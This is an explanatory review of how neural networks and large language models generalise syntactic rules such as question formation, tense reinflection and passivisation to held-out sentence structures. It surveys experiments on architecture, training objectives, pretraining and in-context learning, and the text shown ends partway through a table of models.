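# Out-of-distribution syntactic generalisation in large language models, and why scale does not fully explain the differences between them

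## What does it mean to generalise a syntactic rule to unfamiliar sentences?

Syntax is the part of grammar that governs how words combine into phrases and sentences. A learner generalises a syntactic rule out of distribution when it applies the rule correctly to a kind of sentence that did not appear in its examples. Linguists have discussed this ability in children since the 1960s. Computational linguists later began to test it in neural networks, and now do so in large language models.

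In a typical experiment, researchers show a model examples that fit two rules, one based on grammatical structure and the other only on word order. They then test the model on sentences for which the rules give different answers, to see which rule its answers follow. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families. The models differed widely, and size did not fully account for the differences.

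### Nested sentences and flat input

*How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) gives the example "Can you repeat what the senator next to the cats said?" English speakers know that the senator spoke because "next to the cats" is part of a larger phrase, "the senator next to the cats", which is the subject of "said". A learner that attended only to word order might instead take the noun closest to "said" and conclude that the cats spoke, or take the first noun or pronoun and conclude that "you" did. Both shortcuts give the right answer for many simple sentences, so a learner could easily settle on one of them.

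A language model receives a sentence as a string of words, with nothing to mark where phrases begin and end. Any information it has about how phrases nest inside one another has to come from training.

A hierarchical rule is one that refers to grammatical structure. A linear rule refers only to word order. Yes/no questions show the difference well. To turn "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "have", "do" or "can") to the front: "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" Two rules describe this equally well:

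- Move-main, the hierarchical rule: move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.
- Move-first, the linear rule: move the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front.

The yak sentence has only one auxiliary, so it is compatible with both of them. Telling them apart requires a sentence with two auxiliaries, with the main clause's auxiliary second, as in "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks." Here "that have admired the newt" is a relative clause, a clause that modifies a noun, inside the subject. Without it, the main clause is "My zebras haven't observed the peacocks."

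Move-main ignores the auxiliary inside the subject and moves "haven't" to the front, giving "Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks?" Move-first moves the first auxiliary from the left, which is the "have" inside the relative clause. This gives "Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks?", which is ungrammatical.

### An argument about children

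Questions like these became famous through the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used them to argue that children bring some knowledge of grammar to learning a language. He called this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set it out step by step in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. A child has to pick the correct rule from many candidates, but the speech the child hears is finite and often ambiguous, and is consistent with most of the wrong ones. Children reach the correct rule anyway. A general-purpose learner would have no obvious way of doing this, so children must have a language-specific bias that steers them to it.

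For questions, the premise about speech depends on the decisive sentences being rare. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that they make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children, and they counted 0.22% in their own corpus of child-appropriate text. They also cite experiments in which children aged about four and a half and older consistently followed the hierarchical rule. Critics dispute both the premise and the conclusion. The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz found that the decisive sentences do occur in the speech around children, while others argue that weaker biases, such as a preference for simple grammars, would be enough.

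Neural networks offered a way to test the conclusion, since an experimenter controls everything a network reads. In 2001 John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word, withheld all questions with a relative clause in the subject, and reported that its predictions for such questions still respected structure. Frank and Mathis (2007) objected in *Transformational Networks* that predicting the next word does not require a network to relate a statement to its question, which was what Chomsky's argument concerned. Simple statistics about adjacent words were also enough to separate the grammatical question in such a test from the ungrammatical one.

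Frank and Mathis trained a network to turn statements into questions. It read a statement followed by a cue, and depending on the cue it had to produce either the same statement or the matching question. The 100,000 training sentences left out only one combination, the question cue after a statement with a relative clause in its subject. The network therefore saw many such statements but never had to turn one into a question. Nearly all later work on syntactic transformations has used this setup.

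Such an experiment measures a learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule when its examples fit several. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate the idea with an invented word. If someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick", one learner will go on to call every triangle a blick, another will call every blue object a blick, and the example supports both. McCoy and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in a network's design. Mueller and Linzen use the term more widely, to include whatever a model has learned from earlier training. The wider sense is the useful one for language models, because they have already been trained on a great deal of text before anyone tests them.

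### How a language model learns a task

The scale of a language model usually means its number of parameters, and sometimes also the number of tokens it was trained on. Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Tokens are the words and pieces of words into which software splits a text before the network processes it. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

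Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights further by training it on examples of a particular task. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and further training makes the kinds of output they rate highly more likely.

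In-context learning (ICL) does not change a model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples, or exemplars, in the prompt, and the model has to infer the task from them. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) give the example of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". They propose extending the term to any case where earlier text helps a model predict later text, including plain instructions. Syntax tests use ICL in the narrow sense, with exemplars. In a variation called chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. For a question, the steps might identify the main subject and the main verb phrase, then combine them.

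Experimenters can present their ambiguous examples through fine-tuning or in a prompt. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on 100,000 of them. The in-context learning experiments of 2023 put eight examples in the prompt, or four where a long chain of thought left no room for more.

### Two more tasks

A model might form questions correctly for reasons specific to questions, such as word sequences that are common in them. McCoy and colleagues argued in 2020 that only a consistent preference across tasks points to a general bias towards structure, and they added a second task, tense reinflection, in which the model changes a past-tense sentence to the present. Most English verbs have one past form ("the yak swam", "the yaks swam") but two present forms ("swims", "swim"), so the model must use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

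The hierarchical rule, agree-subject, makes each verb agree with its subject. The linear rule, agree-recent, makes it agree with the nearest noun before it. In the training examples all the nouns have the same number, so both rules give the same present-tense verb, such as "confuses" for "Her newt around your unicorn confused some quail". The rules give different verbs for the test sentence "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras". Agree-subject correctly gives "entertains", to agree with "yak", while agree-recent wrongly gives "entertain", to agree with "ravens".

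The third task is passivisation, in which the model turns an active sentence into a passive one. The hierarchical rule, move-object, moves the object to the front, while the linear rule, move-second, moves the second noun phrase. Both rules give the same passive for "Your quails amused some vulture", because the object is also the second noun phrase. Mueller and Linzen distinguish the rules with "The salamander behind the ravens applauded the peacock." Move-object gives "The peacock was applauded by the salamander behind the ravens", and move-second gives "The ravens were applauded by the salamander."

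The last of these is a grammatical English sentence, and it is wrong only because it describes a different event. In the other two tasks, the linear rule usually produces a string that sounds ungrammatical, so a model might avoid the error just by avoiding odd word sequences. That would not help in passivisation. However, passivisation also requires the model to add a form of "be", change the verb and build a phrase with "by", so there are more ways to make mistakes unrelated to the choice of rule.

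### Training set, ID test and OOD test

The examples come from a small artificial grammar and often mention yaks, newts and walruses. Mueller and colleagues (2022) chose odd sentences so that a model could not rely on word combinations familiar from its pretraining text. Their training examples for questions have either no relative clause or one attached to the object, as in "My zebras have amused some walrus who has waited." In both cases, the main auxiliary is the first auxiliary in the statement. The training set excludes questions formed from statements with a relative clause in the subject.

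In about half of the training examples, the network only has to copy the sentence, as in Frank and Mathis's design, and these examples do include relative clauses in the subject. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) explain in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* that otherwise a network trained from scratch could reasonably infer that subjects never contain relative clauses. The test sentences would then be unfamiliar for a reason unrelated to questions.

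Mueller and colleagues made exactly one of the two auxiliaries in each test sentence negative, because if both were "have", nobody could tell which one had moved. In "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", both auxiliaries also agree with a plural subject. McCoy and colleagues required this in their own data, because otherwise a model could pick the right auxiliary by matching it to the main subject.

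In the formal version of the design, each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input sentence and y the correct output. Write s(x) = 1 if the syntactic feature, such as which auxiliary belongs to the main clause, leads to the correct output for x, and s(x) = 0 if it does not. Write p(x) = 1 or 0 in the same way for the positional feature, such as which auxiliary comes first. The three sets are then:

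- Training set: pairs with s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 1.
- In-distribution (ID) test set: new pairs, also with s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 1.
- Out-of-distribution (OOD) test set: pairs with s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 0.

A learner that uses only p scores 100% on the ID test, because every ID item has p(x) = 1, and 0% on the OOD test, because every OOD item has p(x) = 0. A learner that uses only s scores 100% on both. The ID test therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two learners, however many items it contains.

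Most real scores fall between these extremes. If a model follows the hierarchical rule on a share q of the items and the linear rule on the rest, and makes no other mistakes, it scores 100% on the ID test and q on the OOD test. Real models do make other mistakes, and the ID test roughly indicates how many. A model with a poor ID score has not learned the task, so its OOD score is little evidence of which rule it tends to follow. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat ID accuracy as a rough ceiling on OOD accuracy.

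One weakness of the scheme is that a model may follow neither rule. In 2022 the fine-tuned models nearly always followed one or the other, but the 2023 experiments, which put exemplars in a prompt, found a third pattern in question formation. Under this pattern, which Mueller and colleagues call move-affirmative, the model moves whichever auxiliary is not negative, regardless of its position. Given the zebra sentence, it would start with "Have", just as move-first would. But if the negation is swapped, so that the sentence reads "My zebras that haven't admired the newt have observed the peacocks", move-affirmative again starts with "Have", which is now correct. Because the test sentences balance the two arrangements, a model following this pattern would get about half of the OOD items right without using structure. So would a model that picked one of the two auxiliaries at random. An OOD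 score near 50% is therefore hard to interpret unless it is split by the position of the negative auxiliary.

The third pattern is also odd because it doesn't match the exemplars, in which half of the verbs were negative. Mueller and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining, since affirmative forms are probably more common than negative ones, especially at the start of a question.

### Scoring the answers

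The strictest measure is full-sequence accuracy, the share of outputs that match the correct sentence word for word. It also penalises errors unrelated to the rule. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that their networks often repeated, dropped or confused words, so even the best type of network got only about 13% of the withheld questions exactly right. A low score could mean that the model uses the linear rule, or that it uses the right rule but makes other errors in its output.

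Main auxiliary accuracy measures only whether the first word of the question is the correct auxiliary. Frank and Mathis introduced this measure because their network never produced a complete question of the withheld type. The table applies both measures to possible answers for the original zebra sentence.

| Output | Main auxiliary accuracy | Full-sequence accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
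| Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks? | Correct | Correct | Move-main |
| Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the quails? | Correct | Wrong | Move-main, with one wrong noun |
| Haven't my zebras observed the peacocks? | Correct | Wrong | Right auxiliary, relative clause lost |
| Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks? | Wrong | Wrong | Move-first |
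| Have my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks? | Wrong | Wrong | Move-affirmative |

The third row shows that a model can lose half of the sentence and still get full credit for main auxiliary accuracy, because the metric checks only the first word. The last two rows show that the metric does not distinguish one kind of error from another, so a low score needs a further check before it can be attributed to the move-first rule. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2020 that most of their networks began their output with one of the two auxiliaries in the sentence over 98% of the time, so a wrong first word nearly always indicated the move-first rule. Mueller and colleagues counted in 2022 how often a model moved the first auxiliary, and found that this share and main auxiliary accuracy added up to about 100%.

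In 2023, Mueller and colleagues scored tense reinflection by verb accuracy, which measures whether each verb has the right ending and stands in the right place relative to the other words. This measure does not count mistakes in the nouns, and it includes some verbs on which the two rules agree. In "Your peacocks that admired the raven remembered your vulture", the subject of "admired" is also the nearest noun before it, so only "remembered" can distinguish the rules. McCoy and colleagues had scored only the main verb, which avoids this problem but leaves out the rest of the sentence. With either measure, guessing will often succeed because the ending is either singular or plural.

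Object accuracy is the equivalent measure for passivisation. It checks only whether the model moved the object to the front, so it counts "The peacock was applauded by the ravens" as correct even though the salamander, not the ravens, applauded the peacock.

### What "held out" means for a large model

For the early networks, a "held-out" sentence type was simply one that was absent from the training data. The networks that McCoy and colleagues trained in 2018 started with random weights, had a vocabulary of 66 words, and were trained on no English from outside the experiment, so a question with a relative clause in its subject was entirely new to them.

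For a large language model, the test structure is missing only from the exemplars or the fine-tuning set. The pretraining text is full of ordinary English questions, including some of the decisive kind. Mueller and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 was trained on about 400 billion tokens. At twenty tokens per sentence, that is roughly 20 billion sentences. If only one in ten thousand were a decisive question, well below the rates that Yang and colleagues give for child-appropriate text, the pretraining text would contain about two million of them.

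An OOD test on such a model measures whether it will apply a hierarchical rule that it has had ample opportunity to learn when the task's examples do not require it, rather than whether it can invent the rule from nothing. A high score is therefore less impressive than it would be for a small network, and a low score is more puzzling. Mueller and colleagues list several possible causes of a low score, which the score alone cannot distinguish: the model may not represent sentence structure reliably, it may represent the structure but still favour surface features, or it may just be poor at learning from exemplars.

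The pretraining text may also contain the test itself. The question and tense datasets are on public websites, and Mueller and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the models were trained on them. When they asked the GPT models, the responses did not indicate that the models had seen the data. This is weak evidence, since a model has no dependable record of its training data. Odd sentences about newts keep a model from relying on familiar word combinations, but they don't help if the dataset itself was in the pretraining text.

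A stricter way to hold out a structure, called filtered-corpus training, is to remove it from the pretraining text and train a new model on what is left. Yang and colleagues used corpora of 10 to 50 million words, a plausible range for what a child hears by the age of five. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used up to 5.6 billion tokens. By their account, theirs is the largest study of this kind for grammatical phenomena, and earlier ones used about 100 million tokens or fewer. They trained one model on the full text and another on the text without the phenomenon, and compared them.

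Even a filtered corpus contains indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the phenomenon but still bear on it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia text and estimated how strongly each training sentence had influenced the models' grammatical preferences. For each of 15 phenomena, they then retrained the models without the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon. In all 15 cases, accuracy fell further than when they removed a matched random set, by a median of about 12 percentage points. A model can evidently learn a good deal about one type of sentence from sentences of other types.

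Outsiders can do none of this for models such as GPT-4 or PaLM, because they can't search or filter the training text. For these models, "held out" can only mean that the structure was missing from the prompt or the fine-tuning examples.

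## Where does a preference for sentence structure over word order come from?

A network might apply the hierarchical rule to unfamiliar sentences because of its design, its training procedure, or text it processed earlier. To separate these influences, researchers train small networks from scratch on only the ambiguous examples, which rules out the effect of earlier text, and change one feature of the network or its training at a time.

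### Recurrent networks

McCoy and colleagues began in 2018 with recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. In their networks, an encoder processes the statement, and its final hidden state serves as a summary from which a decoder produces the output word by word. They compared three designs for the component that updates the hidden state: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). They tested each design with and without attention, which gives the decoder access to the hidden states for individual words as well as the summary.

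They trained 100 networks of each type on each of two artificial versions of English, 1,200 networks in all. Every type except the SRN without attention got over 94% of the in-distribution sentences exactly right. But on questions with a relative clause in the subject, only the GRU with attention tended strongly to start with the main auxiliary. The GRU without attention chose the first auxiliary nearly every time, as did most of the LSTMs.

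One of the two artificial languages used the auxiliaries "can", "could", "will" and "would", which never change form. The other used "do", "don't", "does" and "doesn't", which agree with the subject. In "The walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks", the second auxiliary is "do" because it agrees with "walruses", although "newt" is closer. Such sentences are evidence about which words belong together, though they aren't questions. All six types of network chose the main auxiliary significantly more often after training on the language with agreement.

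McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the networks that used the linear rule lacked the information needed for the rule based on sentence structure. They trained simple classifiers to recover facts about a sentence from the encoder's final hidden state. For the LSTMs and the GRU without attention, the classifiers identified the main auxiliary well, so these networks had encoded the relevant information even though they moved the first auxiliary instead. For the GRU with attention, the classifiers recovered the main auxiliary but did poorly on the sentence's fourth word, which suggests that this network succeeded partly because it had discarded information about word order.

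Even the GRU with attention often failed to follow the hierarchical rule. Forming a question means putting an auxiliary at the front and deleting it from its original place. In 21% of its outputs, the network put the second auxiliary at the front but deleted neither, a common mistake among children learning English. In another 24%, it also put the second auxiliary at the front but deleted the first, turning "His newt who can giggle could swim" into "Could his newt who giggle could swim?" Children never made this error in a well-known study of their questions.

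In 2020, McCoy and colleagues added a second type of attention and the tense reinflection task. On question formation, the median main auxiliary accuracy over 100 runs was 78% for the GRU with one type of attention and 64% for the SRN with the other, while no type of LSTM got above 5%. On tense reinflection, none of these networks got above 4%, so whatever led some of them to the right auxiliary was specific to questions.

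McCoy and colleagues traced part of the gap between GRUs and LSTMs to the range of values each network can store. A GRU keeps every number in its hidden state between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM has an additional memory whose numbers can grow without limit. A number that can grow can be used to count words and so track their positions, which may make a rule about the "first" auxiliary easier to learn. When the researchers put the same limit on the LSTM's memory, its accuracy rose from 5% to 43%. When they removed the limit from the GRU, its accuracy fell from 78% to 54%.

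### Networks built around parse trees

A parse tree shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases. A tree-based network computes in the order set by the parse tree. The encoder combines the vectors (lists of numbers) for "my" and "yak" into a vector for "my yak", combines that with the vector for the verb phrase, and continues until one vector represents the whole sentence. The decoder does the reverse, splitting each vector in two until it reaches single words.

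McCoy and colleagues supplied the correct trees for both the input and the output, and compared this network with versions that lacked either the tree-shaped computation or the correct trees. All the networks in the table are GRUs without attention, and the scores are medians on the OOD sentences.

| Network | Question formation (main auxiliary) | Tense reinflection (main verb) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, plain text | 1% | 4% |
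| Sequential, with brackets in the text to mark phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-based, with the same branching pattern for every sentence | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-based, with correct trees | 99% | 94% |

Only the tree-based network with correct trees favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It also got 69% of the withheld questions right word for word, while every other network was close to zero. An LSTM variant called the ON-LSTM, whose design encourages it to build its own tree, scored 5% on each task.

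McCoy and colleagues showed that the tree-based network can also learn a linear rule, so its success was not trivial. When they trained it on examples that clearly followed move-first, it learned the rule perfectly. They concluded that human-like generalisation may require built-in syntactic structure, at least for a learner that has only text. But their successful network received the correct tree for the question as well as the statement, so it had information about the shape of the answer before producing it.

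### Transformers and longer training

Modern language models are transformers, which combine information from different words through many layers of attention rather than a recurrent hidden state. Petty and Frank (*Transformers Generalize Linearly*, 2021) trained small transformers of at most three layers from scratch on ambiguous examples and found that they followed the linear rule.

Two years later, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, reported nearly the opposite result with the same question and tense data as McCoy and colleagues. They gave OOD accuracies below 20% for the earlier transformer studies, and attributed these failures mostly to ending training too soon. Researchers usually stop training when accuracy on a held-out validation set stops rising. Here the validation set, like the ID test, contains only ambiguous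 sentences, so a network that follows the linear rule has no room to improve on it, and training ends before any later change of rule could appear.

Murty and colleagues trained ten transformers at each of several depths for 300,000 steps, far beyond the usual stopping point. At the best depth, average OOD accuracy on questions rose from under 40% at that point to about 90% at the end, and accuracy on tense reinflection rose from under 50% to about 80%. Networks of medium depth did best, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely switched to the hierarchical rule.

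They called the delayed change structural grokking, after grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later does well on new examples of the same kind. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, point out that in structural grokking, by contrast, the network already does well on new examples of the familiar kind before the change, because it has learned a working rule, and later switches to a different rule. They also object that earlier work looked for the cause in architecture or training objective and neglected the make-up of the training data.

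Murty and colleagues measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate the network's own. This score rose during training at every network depth and was highest at the depth where most runs switched to the hierarchical rule. Researchers had also linked grokking to the size of the weights and to how narrowly attention focuses on a few words, but neither property distinguished that depth from the others. The trees that best matched the computation moved towards the correct parse even in networks that never generalised. Like the LSTMs of 2018, these networks contained some trace of the structure but did not use it for the task.

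### What the network has to predict

These experiments differed in training objective as well as training time. Petty and Frank, like McCoy and colleagues, trained their networks to produce an output sentence from an input sentence. Murty and colleagues trained theirs as language models, which predict every word of the text from the words before it. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this difference in objective matters.

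Take "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait." With its full stop and a cue asking for a question, the input has 11 tokens, s₁ to s₁₁. The question "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" supplies the remaining ten, s₁₂ to s₂₁. The training objective is to make this sum as small as possible:

−[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(s₂₁ | s₁, …, s₂₀)]

Here p(s₂ | s₁) is the probability that the network assigns to the second token given the first. The language modelling objective includes all 21 terms. The older objective, sequence-to-sequence training, includes only the last ten, so it does not penalise the network for failing to predict the statement.

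Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers of up to 25 million parameters with five objectives, five runs each, on English and German questions, tense reinflection, passivisation and a simple agreement task. All the objectives gave close to 100% accuracy on nearly all the in-distribution tests. Only language modelling gave high out-of-distribution accuracy on all five tasks, though it averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense reinflection, with some runs at 100% and others well below. Sequence-to-sequence training also did well on tense reinflection, but failed on questions and passivisation.

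These networks all trained for the same 300,000 steps on the question task, so long training alone does not produce the hierarchical rule. Changing the depth, width and number of attention heads did not close the gap on English questions either. The best alternative to language modelling used the same kind of network but scored only the output. It averaged 60% with 12 layers, compared with 76% for language modelling. A GRU also generalised hierarchically on questions when trained as a language model, but not when trained sequence-to-sequence. McCoy and colleagues' conclusion about recurrent designs therefore depended partly on how they trained the networks.

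A likely reason is that learning subject-verb agreement helps a language model predict the statement. After "My walrus by the yaks", the model has to choose between "does" and "do", and the choice depends on "walrus". A sequence-to-sequence network receives the whole statement as input and can copy the auxiliary from it, so identifying the subject helps it less.

### Two rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues found that, before the hierarchical rule takes over, a network can already contain one subnetwork that behaves as if it had learned that rule and another that behaves as if it had learned the linear one. The delay therefore need not mean that the network discards one rule and builds another. The researchers took a partly trained network with 30% OOD accuracy and switched off selected attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, without changing any weights.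 Using 100 OOD examples to decide which heads to keep, they found a subnetwork that scored 100% on the OOD test. They also chose heads to do well on the training examples and badly on the OOD ones, and that subnetwork scored 0% on the OOD test and 100% on the ID test, as the linear rule would.

The linear subnetwork appeared after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both remained in the network for most of the rest of training, while its overall behaviour moved towards the hierarchical rule. The same procedure found neither subnetwork in networks with random weights, so selecting heads did not create them.

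The linear rule seems to persist because the training data fit both rules. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, the network generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find a linear subnetwork. In networks with a single attention head per layer, they could find neither a linear nor a hierarchical subnetwork, yet these networks reached about 70% on the out-of-distribution test. They have no explanation for how those networks work.

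### When the hierarchical grammar is simpler

Ahuja and colleagues argue that although "move the first auxiliary" looks simpler than a rule that refers to main clauses, the comparison changes when a learner has to account for whole sentences. They compared grammars using Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a grammar G given data D is proportional to p(D | G) × p(G). The likelihood, p(D | G), is higher the better the grammar fits the data. They set the prior, p(G), higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules.

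For the agreement task they wrote a hierarchical grammar, which follows agree-subject, and a linear one, which follows agree-recent. A hierarchical grammar can define a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object. The linear grammar produces a sentence from left to right and needs separate rules to keep track of its place. The hierarchical grammar needed 38 rules to generate 180 sentence types, and the linear one needed 63. Two further grammars served as extremes, one a list of memorised sentence types and the other allowing any kind of word to follow any other.

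The table gives log probabilities, so numbers closer to zero are better. The total is the sum of the prior and the likelihood.

| Grammar | Prior (120 sentence types) | Likelihood (120 types) | Total (120 types) | Total (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Memorised list | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word after any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

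With 120 ambiguous sentence types as data, the linear grammar fits slightly better, but the hierarchical grammar is much simpler and so has the best balance of fit and simplicity. With only 12 types, the grammar that allows any order has the best balance. Transformers trained on one set or the other, with 50,000 sentences in each, showed the same pattern. Those trained on 120 types chose the correct main verb in nearly all OOD sentences, while those trained on 12 types were right about half the time and showed no preference for either rule.

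This is a correlation between two datasets and what networks learn from them. It does not show that a transformer compares grammars or even contains one, and Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that it does. They tested only agreement, since a grammar for pairs of statements and questions would be much harder to write. The account also doesn't explain why the hierarchical rule appears so late.

### What pretraining adds

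All the networks discussed so far were trained only on sentences from an artificial grammar. In 2022, Mueller and colleagues tested networks that had first been trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned T5 and BART, two English sequence-to-sequence transformers, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. For comparison, they trained a small LSTM and a small transformer from scratch. Every model scored at least 93% on the ID tests. The table shows how often each model moved the correct auxiliary or object to the front on the OOD tests.

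| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, from scratch | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer, from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

The pretrained models were also much larger and deeper than the others, so Mueller and colleagues replaced their weights with random ones and trained them on the same examples for up to 500 passes through the data. The best score any of them reached during training was 50%. Size and very long training were therefore not enough without pretraining. The pretrained models favoured the hierarchical rule even though their fine-tuning used the sequence-to-sequence objective, which on its own had usually led to the linear rule.

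mT5's pretraining text probably contained very few direct examples of the task, which would be questions next to the matching statements. Mueller and colleagues searched 118.3 million English sentences from that text for such neighbouring sentences and found 13 pairs with at least two auxiliaries, all consistent with move-first. From the frequency of such pairs and of relative clauses in subjects, they estimated that all of mT5's English training text contained about two pairs that would rule out move-first. The model must have learned about sentence structure from other material and then applied it to the task.

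Another experiment suggests how mT5 applies this preference. German passives need two steps that English ones do not: changing the case of the noun phrases and moving the main verb to the end. Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on English passives and on copying German sentences, then had it produce German passives. It moved the correct object to the front, but left the cases unchanged and put the verb where it would go in English. They concluded that the model identifies the relevant phrases and then carries out a learned series of steps, rather than converting one complete sentence pattern into another. If so, mT5 learned to find the object during pretraining and learned the steps during fine-tuning.

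### Building structure into the network

Pretraining needs a great deal of text, and the tree-based network of 2020 needed correct parses. In 2025 researchers tested designs that favour nested structure without needing either. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) added a stack to neural networks. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits nested phrases because a program can store the unfinished main clause when a relative clause begins, process the relative clause, and then retrieve the main clause. Their stacks blend adding, removing and keeping items in varying proportions, so the network can learn to use the stack through ordinary training. The more powerful version, the nondeterministic stack, tracks many possible sequences of actions at once, so it can hold several analyses of an incomplete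 sentence.

They replaced one attention layer in a five-layer transformer with such a stack, and trained networks of about 200,000 parameters as language models until validation results stopped improving. Their scores are the average probability a network assigns to the correct answer, not the share of answers it gets right. The table gives the average of five runs, first for the key word alone (the auxiliary, main verb or object) and then for the whole sentence.

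| OOD test | Standard transformer, key word | Standard transformer, whole sentence | With stack, key word | With stack, whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 65% | 0.5% | 73% | 32% |
| German questions | 87% | 0% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Tense reinflection with "do" | 15% | 15% | 48% | 42% |
| English passives | 53% | 0% | 61% | 0% |

Whether a model appears to prefer the hierarchical rule depends on the task and the measure. On English questions, the standard transformer seems to favour that rule if judged by the first word alone, but it gives the complete linear answer 11% probability and the complete hierarchical answer only 0.5%. Adding the stack reverses this and raises the hierarchical answer to 32%, which is striking for a network trained without parses. The runs varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points around that figure. On tense reinflection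 the stack helps, but the linear answer remains slightly more likely. On German questions and English passives, the stack improves prediction of the key word, but the complete sentence is still almost always wrong.

Structure-inducing language models learn to parse sentences while learning to predict words, without ever seeing a correct parse. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, trained three such designs and an ordinary transformer on about 100 million tokens of English. They tested the models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The ordinary transformer was right on 76.3% of the pairs, and the three structure-inducing models on 73.5%, 72.4% and 69.8%.

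One of the three, GPST, did best on artificial strings of nested brackets, especially when matching brackets were far apart, and slightly outperformed the transformer on English subject-verb agreement. But training the same design again on the same text, with different random starting weights, led to noticeably different trees. Unlike the models in the ambiguous-rule experiments, these models had plenty of ordinary English to learn from. The results suggest that a built-in tendency towards trees adds little once a model has that much text, at least if the model has to discover the trees for itself.

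A network can therefore learn the preference for structure from data, while its design and training procedure make that preference stronger or weaker. Most of these influences are similar across large language models. The GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 models are all transformers without built-in parse trees, pretrained to predict the next token in large, varied collections of text. These shared conditions favour the hierarchical rule, but they cannot explain why one model follows it far more often than another.

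## How differently do large models generalise from examples in a prompt?

The networks in the previous section learned their tasks by adjusting their weights over many thousands of examples, but a large language model can also learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. In a 2023 study, Mueller and colleagues gave ten such models the question and tense tasks with eight examples in the prompt, instead of the 100,000 fine-tuning examples used in the 2022 experiments.

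### The ten models and their prompts

OpenAI built the GPT models, Google built PaLM and Flan-PaLM, and Meta built Llama 2 and CodeLlama. The names in brackets are OpenAI's labels for versions of its models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Share of code | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 175 billion | 400 billion | Unknown | Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated outputs |
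| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | Unknown | 500 billion | 20% | None |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | Unknown | Over 500 billion | Unknown | Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated outputs |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Unknown | Over 500 billion | Unknown | RLHF |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unknown | Over 500 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 5% | None |
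| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | 782 billion | 5% | Fine-tuning on human demonstrations |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 4% | None |
| CodeLlama | 34 billion | 2.5 trillion | 20% | Fine-tuning on human and model-written demonstrations |

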